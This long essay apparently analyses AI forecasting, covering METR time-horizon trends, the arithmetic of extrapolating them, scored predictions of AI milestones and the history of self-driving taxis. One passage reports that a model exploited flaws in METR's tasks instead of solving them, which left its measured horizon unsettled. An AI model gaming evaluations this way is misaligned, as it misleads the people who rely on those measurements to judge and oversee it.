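*Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at its earlier rate. These included Alcock and Brown's Atlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. Whether an event counts as a large jump depends on the measure, since nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per pound of explosive but not clearly in energy per dollar. Large jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in this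 sample, because AI Impacts mostly examined trends where someone already suspected one.

Milestones tend to look sudden to people who have not followed the earlier progress. Korzekwa, who worked on the project, was often surprised to find that progress in the preceding years had been fast enough to account for most or all of a suspected jump. The 1960 laser, for example, followed wartime searchlights whose arc lamps were already more intense than concentrated sunlight, and an even brighter explosive flash from the 1940s.

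An event can still change how fast a series rises. According to Korzekwa, the highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented. Over fifteen years, intensity would have increased less than threefold at the old rate, but it increased about a billionfold at the new one. The trend in computer hardware, by contrast, stayed smooth as one underlying device replaced another. A forecaster can tell whether an event has changed a trend only by measuring for a while afterward.

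### How METR measures a time horizon

The closest thing AI has to a cost curve is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain how they built it:

1. They collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.
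2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a few very slow attempts distort less. For 21 tasks without such attempts, they relied on their own estimates.
3. They ran each AI agent about eight times on each task.
4. For each agent, they fitted a curve linking task length to success.

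If t is the length of the task, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In 2025 the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, and a fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

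The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them, and an agent usually finishes much faster than a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

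Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. It included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14.

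| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (early models keep their old estimates) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend is faster when the fit starts later. Some of the change between the columns comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This makes the line steeper even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new task set is better but measures a slightly different quantity.

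Models soon exceeded the range that version 1.1 could measure, too. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of a little over five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published on November 20, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

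### From a doubling time to a date

Two steps turn the trend into a date:

doublings needed = log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

time needed = doublings needed × doubling time

Going from 16 hours to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. The table also gives results for a working week and a working year, starting from 16 hours.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
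|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |

If the count starts in May 2026, the one-month horizon arrives between about March 2027 and May 2028, and the one-year horizon between early 2028 and mid-2030. These dates are for software tasks at 50% success. Failing half the time matters a great deal to a business. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, requiring 80% success adds 2.3 doublings, or 7 to 16 months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) similarly calculates that 80% success comes about 14 months after 50% success if the horizon doubles every seven months. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and one faulty task could distort the result. It expects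 a similar trend at high success rates.

The choice of a one-month target is also a judgement. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees start being useful after about a month, although learning a job can take from a few weeks to more than a year. They also cited the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would be better than humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant tasks of every kind, and METR's tasks cover only software and research. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's line to a working year but describes the resulting dates as extrapolation and "not a forecast of product replacement". Choosing a year instead of a month makes the date 10 to 25 months later, depending on the doubling time.

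Kwa and colleagues forecast that time horizons would reach one month around mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. They said real forecasts would have larger errors, and Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests how much larger. Across Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, the noise, K, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If time horizons are that noisy, a forecast made in 2025 from six years of data should have an 80% interval more than five years wide, and a forecast of a date two years away should typically be off by about 15 months. These estimates are rough because time horizons have grown faster than any of those technologies improved.

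So far, forecasts from the trend have been off by months. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, as recounted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, giving a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and by May models had reached the 16-hour limit, about half a year ahead of the long-run trend.

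In 2025, the trend gave a more accurate forecast than the leap some people expected. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and starting much larger training runs. According to Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, there were reasonable arguments that these advances would bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of just over two hours. Progress up to then had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

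### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and checkable by computer, unlike the work in most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. On a few real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times predicted. By that comparison, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take somebody who knows the code one to three hours.

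*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the trend using OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own research work. Those figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best 80% horizon on METR's scale in September. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on a broader index of benchmarks, not measured by METR. Critics also suggested to Naam that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

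The forecast depends on whether this gap is constant. If real work always lags the benchmark by a factor of 133, the trend still gives a date, but one about seven doublings later. That is 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 49 if it doubles every seven. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If so, forecasters should extend the workplace series instead. But that series covers only a few months, and the τ²/m term makes a forecast of several years from so short a record almost worthless.

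METR accepts much of this criticism. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The November update adds tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check success, which is a good reason to expect slower progress on tasks that need judgement.

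### Too few long tasks

METR has very few of the long tasks that matter most for a forecast. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take 16 hours or longer, and people had timed only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, which is slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to a month of work. A forecaster could know the doubling time exactly and still be off by more than a year because the starting point is uncertain.

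Cheating by models makes these estimates less reliable. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tasks instead of solving them. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

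The trend's slope is more reliable than its level, because a task that is too easy or too hard affects the estimates for most models in the same direction. The blog post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast date by five to eight months. The rerun could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the slope.

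Whether the trend looks like a straight line also depends on the units. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that AI models get from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the harder stretch in 2024 and 2025, while the doubling time was shortening, so their underlying ability may have improved faster than the horizons suggest. Nobody knows whether the step from 16 hours to 167 hours will be harder or easier than the previous step.

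### A trend that may be speeding up

Growth could depart from the exponential trend in either direction. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR found no sign of growth levelling off. But Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, since it could do tasks of any length that people can do. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before an AGI of that kind arrived.

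The trend may already be accelerating. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If the horizon had been doubling every four months and now doubles every two, going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 7 months instead of 13.5. Using the full range of 1.3 to 3 times, it takes between 4.5 and 10 months.

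Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The formula also applies to the new rate. Farmer and Lafond's method would average a year of doubled speed with the six or seven years before it, which would raise the forecast only a little. Extending the latest year alone sets m to 1, and for a date two years away this more than doubles the variance of the forecast error compared with averaging all the years.

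## How dated predictions of AI milestones have turned out

Forecasts that extend METR's trend have been off by months. Most dated forecasts about AI rely on people's judgement instead, and for a long time nobody could score them because the dates were decades away. Since 2025, enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest collection of such forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 round, whose 2,778 participants had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of the people invited took part, and each was paid $50. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports lower response rates among people in industry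 and highly cited researchers, but no evidence of a strong bias.

Each participant considered four tasks from a list of 39 and gave three year-probability pairs for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each answer, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a task could become feasible before anyone demonstrated it.

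Participants' forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were worded. One question was about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the participants named the year by which this would have a 50% chance of happening, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Combining the two sets of answers gave the 2047 date mentioned in the first section. Asking about every occupation instead of every task gave a much later date, 2116, although a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Participants also expected machines to beat people at every task before machines could fully replace surgeons or AI researchers.

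In the 2022 survey, researchers' forecast of the date by which AI could do every task was 2060. In the next survey it was 2047, 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year over the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. But the dates for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of the difference is that tasks only a few years off had less room to move. The 13-year shift is also smaller than the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking the question.

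### The milestone that researchers ranked last

Of the 39 tasks, participants in 2023 expected solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to take the longest, at 27 years. That put it in 2050, five years after they expected AI to routinely prove publishable theorems and ten years after they expected a machine to be able to wire a new house. More than 1,000 researchers answered a new round of the survey in December 2024, and their median was about 2054, according to a review of recent forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

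AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The 2023 forecast was 24 years too late and the 2024 forecast 28 years too late, even though participants in the later survey answered only 21 months beforehand.

The researchers also got the order wrong. They ranked solving a famous mathematical problem as the hardest milestone on the list, but AI did so while human electricians were still wiring houses. Anyone who had relied on the survey to identify the last milestone would have wrongly concluded in 2026 that AI could already do nearly everything else.

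A strict judge might not count the Riemann proof, because the survey question required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans" and Alpöge guided the model. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, and some problems less famous than the Millennium ones would also have qualified. Disagreement over how much a person helped is unlikely to change the date by two decades.

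Participants may have thought an early success possible even though the median was late. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median of 27 years would imply about a 7% chance within the first three years (1 − 2^(−3/27)). Todd's own forecast for a Millennium problem was 7% by December 2027.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects probability forecasts every month from 339 experts, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) report that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

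One way to compare such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, an expert who gave 10% for 2030 scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and one who gave 50% scores 0.25. This difference is large, but it comes from a single question, and a forecaster who gives 10% to ten unrelated events should expect one of them to happen.

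Some later dates were easier to justify. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 people. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and referees could take years to review a 60,000-page proof.

Todd says he was wrong because the gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights turned out to be smaller than he expected. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to expect the breakthrough, which he predicted in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

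### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who took an AI Digest survey. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

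| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
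| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks because the starting score predates OpenAI's o3, which raised the score to 24%. Forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest a dangerous ability. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why.

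Participants also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy and 30% in help with weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. People can disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive while agreeing about next year's test scores, because some of them think the tests measure little of what matters. A score that both groups expected is about equally likely under either view, so it should barely change anybody's forecast of transformative AI.

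### Forecasts for 2026

Todd's review covers 18 months and many of the LEAP questions. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts also underestimated it but by less, and that those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
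| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

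Most of the panel had lower forecasts than Todd's for the first two rows, so their errors were larger. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often settled halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also expected scores to gain a fixed number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% was as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

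The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a slightly different account of the time horizons. The LEAP panel answered between April 20 and May 11, when the best published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two. Todd's statement that the three-hour horizon the panel forecast had already been reached in April is therefore only roughly right.

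The experts' forecast is close to the long-run trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18, doublings. Over the 8.4 months left in the year, that is one doubling every 7.1 months, almost exactly the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The experts erred by relying on the long-run average when the recent trend was faster.

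The experts' median forecasts also implied that a trend of many years would slow sharply after 2026, though the medians of two questions need not describe any one person's view. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes only 1.23 doublings, so over three to four years each doubling would take about two and a half to three years. If Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours in September 2026, converted from other benchmarks, is right, the eight-hour mark arrived more than three years early and Todd's forecast was also too low.

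Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't fit this round, in which superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did and predicted that AI would reach the eight-hour horizon in 2028. The superforecasters' views had also changed more over the previous nine months. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, where electricity scores 8, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

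### The "AI 2027" scenario

One of the most accurate forecasts Todd reviewed was also one of the most aggressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how AI might automate AI research and then quickly surpass people. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after about 27 to 34 months.

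The scenario described what its writers saw as the single most likely course of events. Their median dates were later, because a project can run many years late but only a little early. Progress slower than the scenario therefore doesn't mean that they were too optimistic.

Some developments have outpaced the scenario. It puts the leading AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. A single figure for the overall pace averages over differences like this.

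The estimate also covers only the early part of the scenario, which mostly extends existing trends in computing, test scores and revenue. The scenario's most important claim is that AI will greatly speed up its own development, with most of the speed-up coming later. Accurate forecasts of revenue and test scores are weak evidence for that claim, because people who reject it could have made the same forecasts.

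### Predictions that came too early

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is much harsher. Of the 11 well-known predictions it lists, 5 had been settled by September 2026, and only 1 of those came true.

| Prediction | Made by | Deadline | Verdict |
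|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning outperforms radiologists, so training should stop | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 2021 | missed |
| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | missed |
| AI agents join the workforce | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 2025 | missed |
| AI is smarter than any human | Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 2025 | missed |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet | 2025 | came true |

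Much of the disagreement between Todd and the website comes from how they score predictions. The website scores only whether the event happened by the deadline, so a prediction that is three months late counts the same as one that is thirty years late. Todd measures how late it was. His measure is more useful for planning, since an official who treated "six months" as "about a year" would have been roughly right. The website also selects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be bold because people are more likely to repeat a bold claim than a cautious one.

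The verdicts also depend on what the website counted. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. That is a claim about ability, but the website graded it by the number of jobs. The number of American radiologists rose 17% between 2014 and 2023, which refutes his advice to stop training them but doesn't settle whether software could read scans better than people by 2021. The Olympiad verdict has a similar problem. Yudkowsky was betting against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and a bet shows only that one side thought the event more likely than the other did.

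### Whether the errors run one way

People asked when AI would reach a measurable level of ability have usually named too late a date. Of the eight forecasts of test scores and time horizons in the tables above, five were too low, two were about right, and one, for SWE-bench Verified, was too high. Researchers surveyed about the Millennium problems also gave dates that were decades too late.

Forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI revenue, although Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The panel also slightly underestimated how much work people do with AI's help. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The predictions that came too early were mostly bold claims by famous people that AI would replace workers or join the workforce.

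Revenue can grow very fast while the economy hardly changes, because even a yearly rate of $100 billion equals only about a third of one per cent of American output. In Sarma and colleagues' terms, the record suggests that people expect capabilities later than they arrive, but it doesn't show that they make the same mistake about the transformation of society, because no forecast of that has come due.

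Moving every current forecast earlier to correct for the bias would count the same evidence twice for forecasters who have already made this correction. Todd says he had fixed his two mistakes by the end of 2025, and the LEAP panel has raised its expectations. The long averages that misled the panel in 2026 would also have been the better guide if progress had returned to its older rate.

Some past forecasts were too early instead of too late. Newell and Simon's chess forecast was nearly thirty years too early. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, participants in the later surveys gave later dates for 15. Those participants may also have been wrong, but their answers suggest that progress between 2016 and 2022 was slower than researchers had expected.

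The questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will tend to be too low together. When the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Sarma and colleagues likewise list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field.

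Many of the scorers had a stake in the result. Todd graded his own predictions, and the AI Futures Project estimated the pace of its own scenario and helped write Epoch AI's review. Two AI models checked the website's verdicts. Even simple results needed some interpretation. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review.

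Broad scenarios are even harder to score. *Introducing LEAP* reports a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario that combines prize-worthy novels, new cancer cures and software engineering that no human can match. A reader objected that the post had misreported what the panel's answers meant. Even if that were settled, AI could fulfil half of the scenario and judges could still disagree about the rest.

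All of these results come from about two years of unusually fast progress. Nobody knows how the same forecasters would do if progress slowed.

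## From AI demonstrations to dependable use

Most predictions that expected AI progress too soon were about work rather than test scores. Driving, reading medical images and writing software are AI capabilities now old enough to show what happens between a demonstration and dependable work. Self-driving cars took 33 years to go from driving on an empty motorway to providing a driverless public taxi service. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision, went from a famous demonstration to a widely sold product in about a year.

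### Driving

In 1987 a five-tonne van that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had equipped with cameras and computers drove itself along an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 km/h. In 1995 his team's Mercedes saloon drove from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly by itself, with a person taking over about every 9 km on average. The same year, a computer steered a minivan for all but about 51 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego (98.2%), while two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University worked the pedals. It took another 25 years for cars to operate without a person on board to drive.

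DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million in 2004 for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert by itself, and the best entry managed about seven. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In November 2007 six finished a 60-mile course through mock city streets with other traffic, though without pedestrians or traffic lights. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. In October 2020, 13 years after the 2007 race seemed to show that cars could handle a city, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs. The service opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024.

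Waymo's robotaxi service is now large for a robotic system but still a tiny part of American transport. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles to five areas it already served (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In February its cars were driving over four million miles a week, roughly one in every 15,000 of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

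Waymo's growth has been uneven. Its fleet doubled from 1,500 to 3,000 cars in the nine months to February 2026, then took eight months to grow by another third, to roughly 4,000. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months, which would require the fleet to double every six months, about three times the recent pace. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state's regulator to count 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, partly because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger.

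The service also does not yet pay for itself. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, though not all of that loss is Waymo's because the division has other businesses.

### Brooks's predictions and the people behind the cars

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, which he has graded every year since. Most give a year before which he thought something would not happen. The table compares four of the predictions, from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026), with the situation in late 2026.

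| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | 14 cities, but no shared use with drivers |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 cities |
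| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | 2032 | Waymo has come close in San Francisco since 2024 |

Brooks's predictions were far more accurate than the car industry's. He collected 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017, and none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. But he was too cautious about Waymo's growth in 2026. In January he thought it had a good shot at reaching 10 cities during the year, and it passed that number by September. His prediction that Waymo won't reach 50 cities by the end of 2027 still looks safe, since it would have to more than triple its current number.

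San Francisco is the disputed case. Brooks wrote that Waymo's service there "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. He does not count his prediction as wrong, because people help the cars remotely and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. This strict standard happens to favour him, since a prediction that something will not happen before a certain year can fail only if it happens early, and a demanding definition of the event makes that harder to establish.

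Brooks says the original idea was a car with no driver on board and no remote driver giving control inputs. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff answer questions from the cars, and the software can reject the answers. If that description is accurate, the San Francisco service meets the original definition, and Brooks's forecast was eight years too pessimistic. He could reply that telling a stuck car where to go is a form of control. On his own street, he once walked towards a Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck. It eventually turned round and left, and he infers that a person had told it which way to go.

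How often the cars need remote help matters more than what to call it. Brooks wrote that they were "believed to" need help every few miles. By Hubbard's figures, the cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles from July to September, or once every 206 miles. That is dozens of times less often, although the count may miss questions that a car sends while moving.

The staffing figures support the same conclusion. In February Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. Round-the-clock staffing at that level takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver works for the whole ride and the wait for the next passenger. Waymo also pays people to clean and charge the cars and to close doors that passengers leave open, at about $20 each time, so the labor saving is smaller than the remote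 staffing figures alone suggest.

Outsiders still know little about remote help at most self-driving companies. Senator Markey's office wrote to seven of them in February 2026, asking among other things how often people intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines, and that Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate.

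Performance can also be worse on some days than an average of one stop every 206 miles suggests. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars met more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. Because the cars run the same software, thousands of them can need confirmation at the same time and block many junctions, whereas a hesitant human driver delays only one.

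### What 98% is worth over fifty steps

The same gap between a good average and dependable work appears in language models. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google assembled 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required right answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Mistakes in seeing what was in an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance but not its worst.

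If a model is always right on 86% of questions and scores 97% on a single try, all its mistakes fall in the other 14%, which it must get right about 79% of the time (0.86 + 0.14 × 0.79 = 0.97). A user who could identify those questions would need to check the model's answers only on those, but the questions look as easy to the user as the others do.

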